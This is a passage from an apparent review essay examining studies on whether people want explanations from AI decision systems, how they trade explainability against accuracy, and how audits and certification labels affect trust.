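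More than 90% of participants didn't change their opinions. Those who did tended to say they were less familiar with AI than they had thought, saw a greater need for regulation, and had a better opinion of using AI in debates. This fits the idea that people want more oversight when they lose confidence in their own understanding, but the evidence is thin. No control group answered the questions twice without the revelation. The participants had also just learned that the researchers had deceived them with AI, which is a reason to want rules regardless of how well one understands the technology. The results also don't show whether the people who felt less familiar with AI were the ones who wanted more regulation.

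Most of the other experiments were done before chatbots were common. Their participants were mainly paid volunteers who read a few sentences about an unnamed algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues also turned away people who were unwilling to write answers, which made sense for a study of explanations but may have left them with unusually patient respondents. Such experiments work well for showing that one description produces a different reaction from another, but are less useful for predicting how someone will feel about a system after using it for a year.

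If people feel they understand judges because judges seem similar to them, they may also feel they understand a chatbot, which chats, apologises and gives reasons. Their felt understanding should then start high and fall sharply when they try to explain how the chatbot works. Researchers could test this by repeating the parole experiment with a chatbot in place of the algorithm.

Chatbots can make other AI systems feel more understandable. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), researchers added explanations written by a language model to charts that show how an AI system makes decisions. Average felt understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust also rose. Higher trust is good only if the system deserves it, and these ratings don't measure whether people became better at spotting its mistakes.

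### Is the double standard a mistake?

If people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly think they understand humans, the extra demand may be a mistake. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, before most of the experiments. They point out that people who decide on loans or parole rely partly on hunches and first impressions, that humans often misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, and that the brain is largely a black box too. They therefore worry that regulators will hold algorithms to a standard no human could meet.

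They still support a legal right to an explanation from companies, but they object to explanations that try to expose a system's inner workings when a human official would only have to give the main reasons for a decision. On this view, a rejected loan applicant should learn, for example, that her short work history counted most against her.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that reasons of this kind sometimes leave out what matters. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. Saying that the plane's stability system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down leaves out that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which failed. Investigators could learn this only by studying the design. People can also inspect and change an algorithm much more easily than a brain, which makes them more responsible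 for what it does.

The two positions can be reconciled because they suit different audiences. An applicant needs reasons she can act on or dispute, while an investigator or auditor needs access to the design and can use details the applicant would not understand.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some systems have no reasons that can be stated in human terms. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a combination of pixels that matches no human concept, and a simplified explanation may misrepresent what the network computes. Interpretability research has eased this problem since 2021 but hasn't removed it.

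Software and people also differ in scale. A prejudiced recruiter affects the people she interviews, whereas many employers may use the same software. Treyger and colleagues report that HireVue, a company whose video-interview software analysed applicants' faces, refused to reveal criteria that affected millions of jobseekers. They also describe a Michigan system that produced thousands of false findings of benefit fraud between 2013 and 2015. But fixing one program is easier than retraining a thousand officials. Scale is therefore a strong reason to check a program before anyone relies on it, but a weaker reason to give each applicant a more detailed explanation.

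Critics have also said that humans, unlike machines, can answer questions about their decisions. This difference was clearer in 2018 than it is now, because a language model can keep answering follow-up questions. But people may not learn anything true from its reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read reasoning that AI models had written and tried to identify which steps depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when a large majority agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time. Human explanations can be unreliable too, as Zerilli and colleagues stress, but an official who lies about her reasons can lose her job, and her colleagues may be able to contradict her.

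Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that humans may be as opaque as AI but argues that their opacity is less dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so people have a fair idea of how a judge might go wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may fail in new ways. Some of Hill's examples are remote, such as an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but others are more ordinary. A hiring system could discriminate through a combination of facts that no prejudiced recruiter would think of, and an investigator who looked only for familiar prejudices would miss it. This argument seems the best defence of a double standard, because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding humans well. It supports testing and continued monitoring at least as much as explanation, since a plausible reason from the system could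 hide an unfamiliar fault.

Bonezzi and colleagues agree with Zerilli and colleagues, provided the algorithms are more accurate. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes their conclusion that stricter transparency standards for inscrutable but more accurate algorithms "may ultimately be impractical and perhaps detrimental to social welfare". The magazine points out that the accuracy condition matters because someone has to show that a particular algorithm really is better at hiring, diagnosis or sentencing.

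Even when an algorithm is more accurate, we can't infer from the illusion of understanding which standard should change. Someone who discovers that she can't explain how a judge assesses a prisoner might want less explanation from algorithms or more from judges. Respondents in the sentencing experiment already wanted a good deal of explanation from judges, so the second reaction may be at least as common.

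## Experiments and citizens' juries on what people give up for an explanation

People give up nothing when they tell a researcher that an algorithm's decisions should have to be explained, but in practice explanations can have drawbacks. A lender that uses only models its staff can explain may misjudge more borrowers, and a loan officer who reads why an applicant scored badly may learn something she would rather not know. Researchers have studied what people will give up for an explanation through hypothetical ratings, citizens' juries and decisions about real loans. The results seem to conflict. Participants in American experiments favoured accuracy over explanation, respondents to a British survey appeared to favour explanation, and jurors in two English cities favoured accuracy in healthcare but not in criminal justice.

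### Ratings and a slider

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in total. In the first three, participants read short descriptions of real uses of AI, from reviewing parole to organising photos. They rated how important it was for each system to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". A system counted as explainable if someone could explain its decisions in non-technical terms.

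The average rating was 3.70 in a sample matched to the US population and 3.68 in one matched to the UK population, on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). Nine people who didn't know the researchers' hypotheses had sorted the AI uses by how much was at stake and whether the AI was allocating something scarce.

| Difference in average importance rating | US sample (258 people) | UK sample (246 people) |
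|---|---|---|
| Medium stakes compared with low stakes | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| High stakes compared with low stakes | +1.49 | +1.52 |
| Scarce resource compared with none | +0.58 | +0.57 |

Almost every use that involved a scarce resource also had high stakes, so these figures can't separate their effects. Nussberger and colleagues varied the two independently in invented cases, such as a flu that was mild or deadly and a vaccine that was plentiful or scarce. Among 84 Americans, high stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49. This is good evidence that both make people care more about explanations, at least when they see the versions side by side.

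The researchers recruited 120 people for that study but excluded 36 who twice failed questions about the definition and the task. If three in ten paid volunteers can't follow a short definition of "explainable AI" and an instruction for using it, respondents in ordinary polls may mean many different things when they ask for explanations.

Nussberger and colleagues tested whether people want explanations only because they suspect that a system makes mistakes. They asked 261 Americans about systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Ratings were slightly lower for the more accurate systems, but the average never fell below 3.72. Most people evidently either wanted an explanation for some reason besides catching errors or thought that one wrong decision in ten was still a lot.

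Unlike these participants, the 112 people in the next study had to trade off accuracy against explainability. They moved a slider between two imaginary systems, one "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and the other "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". On average, they leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce.

People were most willing to give up explanations in the cases where they had rated them most important. These two results are compatible, although Nussberger and colleagues call the attitudes "capricious". An importance rating doesn't measure how much people value what they would lose to get an explanation. Suppose someone values an explanation at 2 and extra accuracy at 3 when a decision is trivial, and values them at 4 and 8 when it is serious. She will rate explanations as more important for the serious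 decision, and she will also be more willing to give one up for accuracy.

### How far people leaned towards accuracy

Nussberger and colleagues repeated the slider study with 1,344 Americans, each of whom saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. The average answer was −0.32, where 0 means indifference and negative numbers mean a preference for accuracy. High stakes moved it another 0.28 towards accuracy, and scarcity moved it 0.15.

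The article's text describes the ends of the slider in words but doesn't give their numerical values, so these figures are hard to interpret on their own. But its other statistics limit how far the average person could have leaned towards accuracy. The average of −0.32 was 19 standard errors from zero across 6,720 answers, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. Answers can't vary that much unless the ends of the slider are at least 1.4 from the middle, so the average person went less than a quarter of the way from indifference to complete accuracy. The standard deviation was also more than four times as large as the average, so many people probably leaned towards explanation.

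In this version, Nussberger and colleagues report tiny effects of 0.06 standard deviations for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity, and the scarcity effect could easily be zero. The published numbers aren't quite consistent, because a shift of 0.28 would be closer to 0.2 standard deviations given the spread, but even 0.2 is a small effect. In a further experiment that didn't mention how high or low the stakes and scarcity could be, scarcity had no reliable effect. People seem to adjust their preferences to the stakes mainly when someone draws their attention to the contrast, and a patient or job applicant normally sees only her own case.

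The slider had some other problems. A system that is never right is useless, so hardly anyone had reason to move the slider all the way to the explainable end. The instructions defined an accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that this wording may have made accuracy more attractive. Participants also didn't know how many extra mistakes they would have to accept to get an explanation. Someone might accept one more wrong decision in a thousand for an explanation, but refuse one more in ten.

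Before rating anything in the first study, 170 people said how well they thought people with and without computer science training could explain an AI's decisions, a question missing from the opinion polls. Comparing those answers with the importance ratings would show whether people who think even experts can't explain AI want explanations less, as they might if they thought asking was futile.

### Two juries in Manchester and Coventry

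A citizens' jury gives people much more time. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues report on two five-day juries of 18 people each, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers chose the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and prior comfort with automated decisions. Jurors received £500 each, heard from expert witnesses and discussed the evidence in small groups. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, helped fund the work and wanted the results for its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

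The jurors voted on which of three systems organisations should choose for each of four uses of AI. System A followed hand-written rules and could fully explain its decisions, but was less accurate than a human expert. System B matched an expert and could show which facts mattered but not how. System C was a deep-learning system that outperformed experts but gave no explanation.

| Use of AI | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (no explanation, most accurate) |
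|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

At least 25 of the 36 jurors must have chosen the opaque system for kidney transplants and rejected it for decisions about offenders. The same people made both choices after the same five days, so the difference can't come from one group understanding AI better than another. The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 chose System B.

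### Why jurors treated healthcare differently

Some of the jurors' reasons concerned what someone could do with an explanation. A witness had told them that people who have had a stroke don't usually ask how doctors diagnosed it. In Coventry, jurors compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to improve her next application, and an offender could learn what to work on in rehabilitation.

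Jurors also doubted that accuracy meant much outside medicine. They didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job, so they saw little point in a system that was slightly better at finding that person. One juror didn't believe that AI could discern anything as abstract as someone's potential to reoffend. Doctors can later confirm whether a system that is 95% accurate at spotting strokes was right about a patient, but it is much less clear what accuracy means for a hiring system trained on a company's past choices.

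The third reason was bias. Nobody raised it about strokes, but jurors worried that data on recruitment and crime would contain old prejudices, and they thought an explanation would help people find and challenge them. But others said that human decisions in these fields are biased too and that AI might correct them. One juror noted that the kidney system could widen health inequalities, because patients have to be fairly healthy to get a transplant and the system would learn from data containing little about how sicker patients might do.

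Jurors who accepted an unexplained kidney match still expected a doctor to tell the patient and answer her questions. They also asked who would be responsible if an opaque system made a fatal mistake. They held the stroke system to no higher standard than doctors, who don't normally explain how they reached a diagnosis. People in the experiments on felt understanding, by contrast, held machines to a higher standard than humans.

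Van der Veer and colleagues point out a weakness in the comparison between healthcare and the other two uses. The healthcare witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other uses, the jury heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. Hearing from such people would probably have made jurors want explanations even more, so the votes may understate the gap. But the organisers didn't vary the witnesses, and a kidney patient who wanted the best possible match may have influenced the healthcare votes just as much.

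Jurors can also remain mistaken after five days of evidence. Explaining a vote on the criminal justice system, one Manchester juror wrote that System A was as accurate as a human. According to van der Veer and colleagues, it was less accurate than a human expert.

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a blanket right to an explanation may not match what citizens want, and that rules should differ between fields. The jurors' votes support this conclusion about which system to choose, but they are weaker evidence against a right to ask for an explanation. Of the 36 jurors, 10 thought it at least fairly important for a stroke patient to receive one, and 13 thought so for a kidney patient. When the majority chooses a system for its accuracy, people who want an explanation can't get one from it, even though those who don't want one could ignore a right to it.

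### A survey that seems to disagree

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 4,010 British adults a similar question in November and December 2022, two years before their 2024 survey. Respondents first read that it may not always be possible to explain how an AI system made a decision, then chose the statement closest to their opinion.

| Statement | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
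| The most accurate AI decision is more important than an explanation | 10% |
| In some circumstances there should be an explanation, even if that makes the decision less accurate | 26% |
| There should always be an explanation, even if that makes all AI decisions less accurate | 22% |
| Humans, not computers, should always make the decisions and be able to explain them | 31% |

The answers do not fully support the two institutes' conclusion that the British public values explainability over accuracy. Only 48% chose one of the two statements in favour of accepting less accurate AI in return for explanations. The most popular answer was to reject AI decisions altogether, and people may have picked it because they wanted a human to talk to or because they think humans are more accurate. It was the top choice among people aged 45 and over, while those under 45 most often chose "in some circumstances".

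Most of the jurors would have had trouble answering this question. Someone who voted for the opaque kidney system and the explainable criminal justice system could only sensibly choose "in some circumstances", which the institutes count as support for explanation. The statement about accuracy had no moderate version, and few people will say that accuracy always matters more. The survey report also cites the two juries as evidence that people put explainability first. The largest group in the vote on offenders did, but both healthcare votes went the other way.

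A randomised experiment better shows how much the area of use matters to people who haven't spent a week on the subject. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people, most of them in Britain, to choose a system on behalf of an organisation. The options were 75% accurate and fully transparent, 85% accurate and partly transparent, or 95% accurate and not transparent. Each participant chose for one randomly assigned purpose, which was predicting an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring loans or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

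People favoured accuracy more in medicine than in the other three fields, as the jurors had, but the difference was modest. The published model implies that about 41% of people who saw error rates and didn't expect to justify their choice would take the opaque system for the eye disease, and 27% would for hiring. The field, the wording and the need to justify the choice together explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices.

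Between 86% and 92% of jurors chose the opaque system in healthcare, more than twice the share in this experiment. Deliberation may have produced that near-consensus, but so may other differences between the studies. The jurors considered strokes and kidney transplants, which are more urgent than a slow eye disease, their opaque system was explicitly better than a human expert, and they heard from patients' representatives. Testing the effect of deliberation would require randomly assigning people to either a jury or a seven-minute questionnaire with the same scenarios, which nobody has done.

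Hunsicker and colleagues also found that people who generally trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, while people who enjoy exploring technology tended to choose transparency. Some people may therefore want explanations because they like understanding systems, not because technology frightens them.

### Whether accuracy and interpretability have to conflict

All these studies presented participants with a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The slider study explained that a more accurate AI is often less explainable, the jury's organisers chose accuracy levels to give clear choices rather than to match real systems, and the British survey built the trade-off into its answer options. In a draft paper, Grote and Buchholz, who work on the philosophy and ethics of machine learning, describe the more general view that anyone choosing a machine-learning model has to balance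 accurate predictions against a model that people can interpret.

A little mathematics shows what is right about this. Call the set of all possible models F, and the set of models simple enough for a person to follow S. Since S is part of F, the best model in F is at least as accurate as the best model in S:

best accuracy in F ≥ best accuracy in S

Restricting the choice to simple models can therefore never raise the best possible accuracy, but it may lower it only negligibly or not at all. If each fact about a borrower raises or lowers the risk more or less independently, a short list of weights will predict that risk almost as well as any complex model could. A complex model may even do worse on new borrowers, because it can fit coincidences in the training data. Complex models have an advantage when facts matter mainly in combination, as the pixels in a scan do.

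Van der Veer and colleagues say that relatively simple models sometimes match complex ones in healthcare, in which case there is no trade-off. They suggest that developers could run a simple model alongside a complex one and show users both results. A regulator could go further and ask any company that justifies an opaque model by its accuracy to build the best readable model it can and report how much accuracy it loses. If the loss is a tenth of a percentage point, the jurors' votes for System C don't support the opaque model, because the jurors were choosing a system that beat human experts over one that fell short of them.

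Anyone who wants what large language models can do has to accept some opacity, at least for now, but a lender that scores applications on a few dozen facts has a much weaker excuse for opacity.

Officials sometimes claim a conflict between accuracy and explainability where none exists. Nussberger and colleagues describe a plan for allocating Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline healthcare workers. Those responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that someone had written by hand. People who have come to believe, from experts or surveys, that good AI must be inexplicable would be more likely to accept such an excuse.

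### Loan officers who preferred not to know

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied people using an AI system to judge someone else. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. Their answers could decide what happened to real $10,000 loans, so an explanation could affect a stranger as well as the participant's bonus.

Participants saw the profiles of two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one as low risk and the other as high risk. In the design registered in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), participants could approve both borrowers or only one. Some first chose whether to see the AI's prediction, and many chose whether to see an explanation of it. According to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, a random half of participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. The others received $1.00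 if the loan was repaid, so they had the same interest as the lender.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants wanted the prediction, but only about 45% wanted the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener on the prediction and less keen on the explanation. Altiorem reports that they were 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, more likely to avoid the explanation, which implies that about 54% of them avoided it, compared with about 45% of participants with a fixed bonus.

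Chan attributes the difference to wilful ignorance. An explanation could show a participant that the AI had marked a borrower down for being a woman or for not being white. She would then have to either knowingly go along with discrimination or risk her bonus. If she never looked at the explanation, she could follow the AI's recommendation and tell herself that her decision was about money.

Explanations showing that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, an increase of about 41%. So the loan officers who avoided explanations had some reason to expect that reading one would change what they felt they ought to do.

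They might also have been saving time, or have found explanations boring. Chan tested this by replacing the borrowers' race and gender with a meaningless detail, which in the registered design was whether their phone number was odd or even. Boredom would have had much the same effect in every version, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the difference between the two payment groups almost vanished with this change. The difference was about 10 points when the experiment drew attention to checking for fairness.

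In another part of the experiment, participants could pay a small amount to cut the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation. According to Altiorem, these penalties were 51% higher for loan officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part. Participants evidently blamed the officers for avoiding the explanation.

The participants weren't real loan officers, and a dollar is a small incentive. A bank employee may have far more money at stake, but also has managers, auditors and anti-discrimination law to worry about, so avoidance in a real bank could be higher or lower. Nearly half of the people with nothing to gain from repayment also skipped the explanation, and incentives account for only a minority of the avoidance.

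Even so, how often a lender's staff open the "why this score?" page is a poor measure of whether explanations are useful, because staff may leave it closed to avoid learning something important. Rejected applicants have the opposite interest, but in this experiment they had no say in whether anyone looked.

### Undervaluing explanations

Chan's second experiment left out discrimination and tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them. Participants earned more if they correctly predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation revealing whether the gap was the reason.

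They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the AI had labeled the borrower high-risk because of the gap, it had probably mistaken a harmless period of study for a bad sign, and a participant could discount its warning. If the label had some other cause, the warning still applied. Without the explanation, a participant couldn't tell which was true, so the new fact was of limited use.

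Instead, the amount people would pay fell by 25.6%. They may have felt that they now knew all about the gap. When Chan walked participants through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7%. The payment method, a standard procedure, gave people no reason to bargain. A random draw sets the price, and people buy only if it is no higher than the amount they named, so they do best by naming what the explanation is worth to them.

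This result affects how to read all the other evidence on demand, because people who don't ask for an explanation may not see how they could use it. A rejected borrower knows things about her own life that the lender doesn't, and with an explanation she would know which of them to mention in an appeal. But she won't ask for one if she undervalues explanations as Chan's participants did.

### Whether explanations improve judgement

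An explanation is worth giving something up for only if it helps people decide better or challenge a decision. The evidence that explanations help people decide better is mixed. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital each diagnosed 15 real cases and were paid for accuracy. The students gave their own diagnosis, received advice from GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, and then revised their answer. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, and a random half of the students also saw an explanation for it.

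Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The explanations made all advice more persuasive and didn't help students tell good advice from bad. Students treated explained advice as correct in 88% of the cases where it was correct and 79% of the cases where it was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues put the net effect of explanations at +3.2 points, but that seems to leave out the loss when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 73.4% of the time, the gain from the cases it gets right is 0.734 × 4.3, or about 3.2 points, and the loss from the cases it gets wrong is 0.266 × 4.6, or about 1.2 points. The net benefit is therefore about 1.9 points. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average as long as the AI was right more than about 52% of the time.

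The researchers also present uncertain students as the most vulnerable, because they lost 14.4 points when the explanation was wrong. But they gained 13.8 points when it was correct, and correct explanations were nearly three times as common, so by the same calculation they gained more than 6 points on average. The explanations were still bad for the patients whose cases the AI got wrong. A more accurate AI would harm fewer patients this way, though doctors might become less alert to its rare mistakes.

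Khanna and colleagues propose that medical systems should show an explanation only when the AI is confident enough, and calculate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing one. This would work only if the AI's confidence reliably indicated whether it was right. Doctors would also soon learn that a missing explanation means the AI is unsure, which might be the most useful information they get.

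Experienced professionals seem to have the same problem. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The research suggests that people may make worse decisions with an AI that explains its reasoning than with one that only makes a recommendation.

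Explanations and confidence are also linked outside the laboratory. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) reports a survey of 342 people in South Korea about an AI system they used. People who felt they understood the system tended to trust it more, though trust was more closely related to how accurate they thought it was. Those who trusted it more were also more likely to say they could judge when to trust it. Rehman didn't test whether they could, and acknowledges that one survey can't show causation.

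If an explanation can make people more confident in a wrong diagnosis, an empty one might do so too. An empty explanation, such as "our system considered many aspects of your application", looks like a reason but contains no information about the decision. Chan's registered design includes a version close to this, which only vaguely describes how a neural network predicts risk, while the other versions show which facts counted against the borrower. Researchers could separate reassurance from understanding in a similar way, by giving one group no explanation, another an empty one and a third a real one, then comparing how confident people were and how many of the AI's mistakes they caught. If the empty explanation raised confidence as much as the real one, customer satisfaction would not be evidence that a company had explained anything.

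Rehman cites earlier research in which the benefit of an explanation depended largely on whether it let people check the answer. This may be why Khanna and colleagues found that people distinguished so little between good and bad advice. A medical student who reads that certain symptoms point to a disease can't confirm the diagnosis without further tests, but a loan applicant who reads that the lender counted three missed payments knows whether she missed them. Explanations may therefore be more useful to the people a system judges than to the professionals who use it, but nearly all of these experiments tested professionals or people playing that role.

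### What acceptance means in each design

Participants who move a slider towards accuracy are ranking two qualities of an imaginary system that doesn't affect them. They accept opacity only because the researchers told them it would make the system more accurate. A company can't treat their answers as support for its own opaque system unless it can show that a more understandable one would make more mistakes. Even then, the answers wouldn't show how many mistakes participants would tolerate.

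The jurors' votes are closer to perceived legitimacy. The jurors said which systems organisations ought to use, after hearing evidence and having to defend their views to others. Many also assumed that a doctor would deliver the result and that someone would answer for mistakes, so they were accepting the whole arrangement, not just the software. A hospital that bought System C and got rid of the doctor would not be doing what those jurors voted for. Thirty-six people can't represent a country, but their reasons are more useful to a policymaker than a percentage because she can check whether those reasons apply to the system she is considering.

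Chan's loan officers accepted opacity in the sense that they acted on a prediction without asking what it was based on. Some did this to avoid responsibility, and their behavior is not evidence of whether they, or the borrowers, thought the decision was rightful.

None of these studies gave the choice to people whom a system had judged. A lender could do so by offering rejected applicants a second assessment, either from its most accurate model or from a slightly less accurate one that gives reasons, and publishing both error rates. Applicants would have a loan at stake and could check the explanation against facts they know. They might still choose wrongly by undervaluing the reasons, as Chan's participants did. The lender would therefore also need to record which group got more wrong decisions reversed.

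## Experiments on audits, labels and human supervisors

People who can't use an explanation, or don't have time to study one, can rely on someone who checks the system for them, as most people already do with lifts and medicines. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) calls an institution in this role a "trust surrogate", because the consumer trusts the institution rather than the AI.

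Relying on an auditor makes sense only for someone who believes both that it is possible to check the system and that the auditor is honest and competent. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a job applicant thinks that a share *p* of hiring systems are good, that good systems pass an audit with probability *g*, and that bad ones pass with probability *b*. When she learns that a system has passed, she should put the chance that it is good at

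*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose an applicant thinks that 60% of systems are good, and that 90% of good systems pass an audit but only 30% of bad ones do. If a system passes, her estimate of the chance that it is good should rise from 60% to about 82%. If she thinks bad systems pass as often as good ones, a label showing that the system passed should leave her estimate at 60%. She might think so because she believes nobody can understand AI and auditors can only guess, or because she believes auditors pass anyone who pays them. Proof that the auditor is independent would reassure an applicant who suspects corruption, but not one who thinks nobody can understand the system.

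An auditor can test a hiring system without knowing how it works, by sending it a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. The belief that nobody can check AI is therefore too sweeping. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) credits outsiders such as journalists, academics and regulators with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias, in fields including hiring, tenant screening and criminal justice. Outside testing can reveal a particular fault in a system but can't rule out others.

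### How much trust a label adds

Audits seem to improve how the public views companies. In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, participants rewarded firms for auditing their AI, but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. The study included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options with randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Experiments on certification labels better show how much trust an audit might add.

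Scharowski and colleagues ran an early experiment on audit labels, using a real Swiss label for digital services. To earn it, a company must satisfy outside auditors on 35 criteria. The researchers interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss adults, who each picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. Participants rated both from 0 to 100, read about the label, and rated them again, assuming the AI had received it.

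| | Without label | With label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

The label raised trust more when the stakes were high, but people still trusted a certified AI with a serious decision less than an uncertified one with a trivial decision. Some of the gain may not be due to the label. Everyone rated the same AI before and after reading about the label, so participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find, and no comparison group rated the AI twice without a label.

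De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues avoided this problem in *Beyond Black Boxes* (*Psychology and Marketing*, September 2026) by randomly assigning people to see a label or not in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that uses a fictional AI system, "MyJob", to decide whom to interview. Some saw a simple label with a short explanation of what it meant. In the second experiment, others saw a more detailed label that also listed a European expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

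The two teams used different scales, so the table below gives each gain as a share of the full scale. For the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, the table shows gains in cognitive trust, their term for belief in the system's competence and reliability.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Gain in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302 Swiss adults | Existing Swiss label | 9% |
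| De Almeida and colleagues, first | 128, mostly young and in Germany | Simple | 16% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second | 232, mostly young and in Germany | Simple | 34% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second | The same experiment | Detailed | 44% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third | 846, matched to the UK population | Detailed | 13% |

The second experiment used the same AI system, the same simple label and similar people as the first, but found more than twice the gain. The margins of error don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and de Almeida and colleagues don't offer another. The third experiment had by far the best sample and found less than a third of the gain that the detailed label had produced in the second, so a label like this probably adds closer to 13% than 44%.

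The detailed label produced more trust than the simple one in the only experiment that compared them. Some of that extra trust is reasonable, because the list of seven requirements shows people what the auditors were looking for. But it doesn't show how well the system met any of them, and participants may have been responding to the length of the list.

Participants also became more willing to use the labelled systems, which de Almeida and colleagues attribute to higher trust on the basis of their statistical models. The models can't establish that trust came first, because people rated trust and willingness in the same sitting. Willingness to use is also an odd measure for a hiring system, because the employer chooses the system and an applicant who objects can only look for a job elsewhere.

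In Belgium, however, Kleizen and colleagues (2023) found that information about ethical safeguards in government AI did little for people's trust. This doesn't necessarily contradict the label experiments. Nobody had an opinion of MyJob before reading that experts had approved it, but Belgians have years of experience with their government, which a few sentences about safeguards are unlikely to outweigh. They may also have read the information as the government vouching for itself, more like a self-audit than an external one. If so, labels will work better for products people know nothing about than for public bodies they have to deal with.

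### What happens to systems without a label

In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues also tested whether a label on one AI system makes people think less of another. Each participant rated two systems. For half the participants, one of the two had the detailed label, and for the other half neither did.

| Average rating (out of 7) | One system labelled | Neither labelled |
|---|---|---|
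| Competence and reliability of the system that could have a label | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Competence and reliability of the other system | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Willingness to use the system that could have a label | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Willingness to use the other system | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label lowered the other system's rating by about 0.3 points, more than a third of the labelled system's gain in perceived competence. A company could therefore lose customers because a competitor's product has a label, even if its own product is just as good.

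How much less people should trust the unlabelled system depends on how many systems have been audited. Take the applicant who thinks that 60% of hiring systems are good, and that audits pass 90% of good systems and 30% of bad ones. If auditors examine every system, one without a label has failed, and she should put the chance that it is good at only 18%. If they have examined one system in ten, chosen at random, the chance is still 58%, because most unlabelled systems have never been audited. Participants read that the unlabelled system "has not received a certification label", but not whether anyone had audited it. No AI label is in wide use yet, so a missing one should count for very little.

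That sentence about the missing label may also have inflated the gain for the labelled system. Everyone in the third experiment had read that some AI systems are certified, so people who saw no label knew they were judging a system without one. In a shop, they probably wouldn't have noticed that the label was missing.

### Which certifiers people prefer

Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 British adults how much they would approve of a given type of body certifying AI. The examples covered eight kinds of decision, including allocating social housing, reading medical scans and pricing insurance. Each participant rated only one type of certifier, and all of them read that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards.

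| Certifier | Average approval (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Government institution | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial auditor | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Only the government's lead over the commercial auditor and the company itself was statistically significant. That lead was clear for decisions about health and safety, but not for those about finance or social benefits. Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain partly because trust in government is unusually low there, so a preference for government certifiers may be stronger elsewhere.

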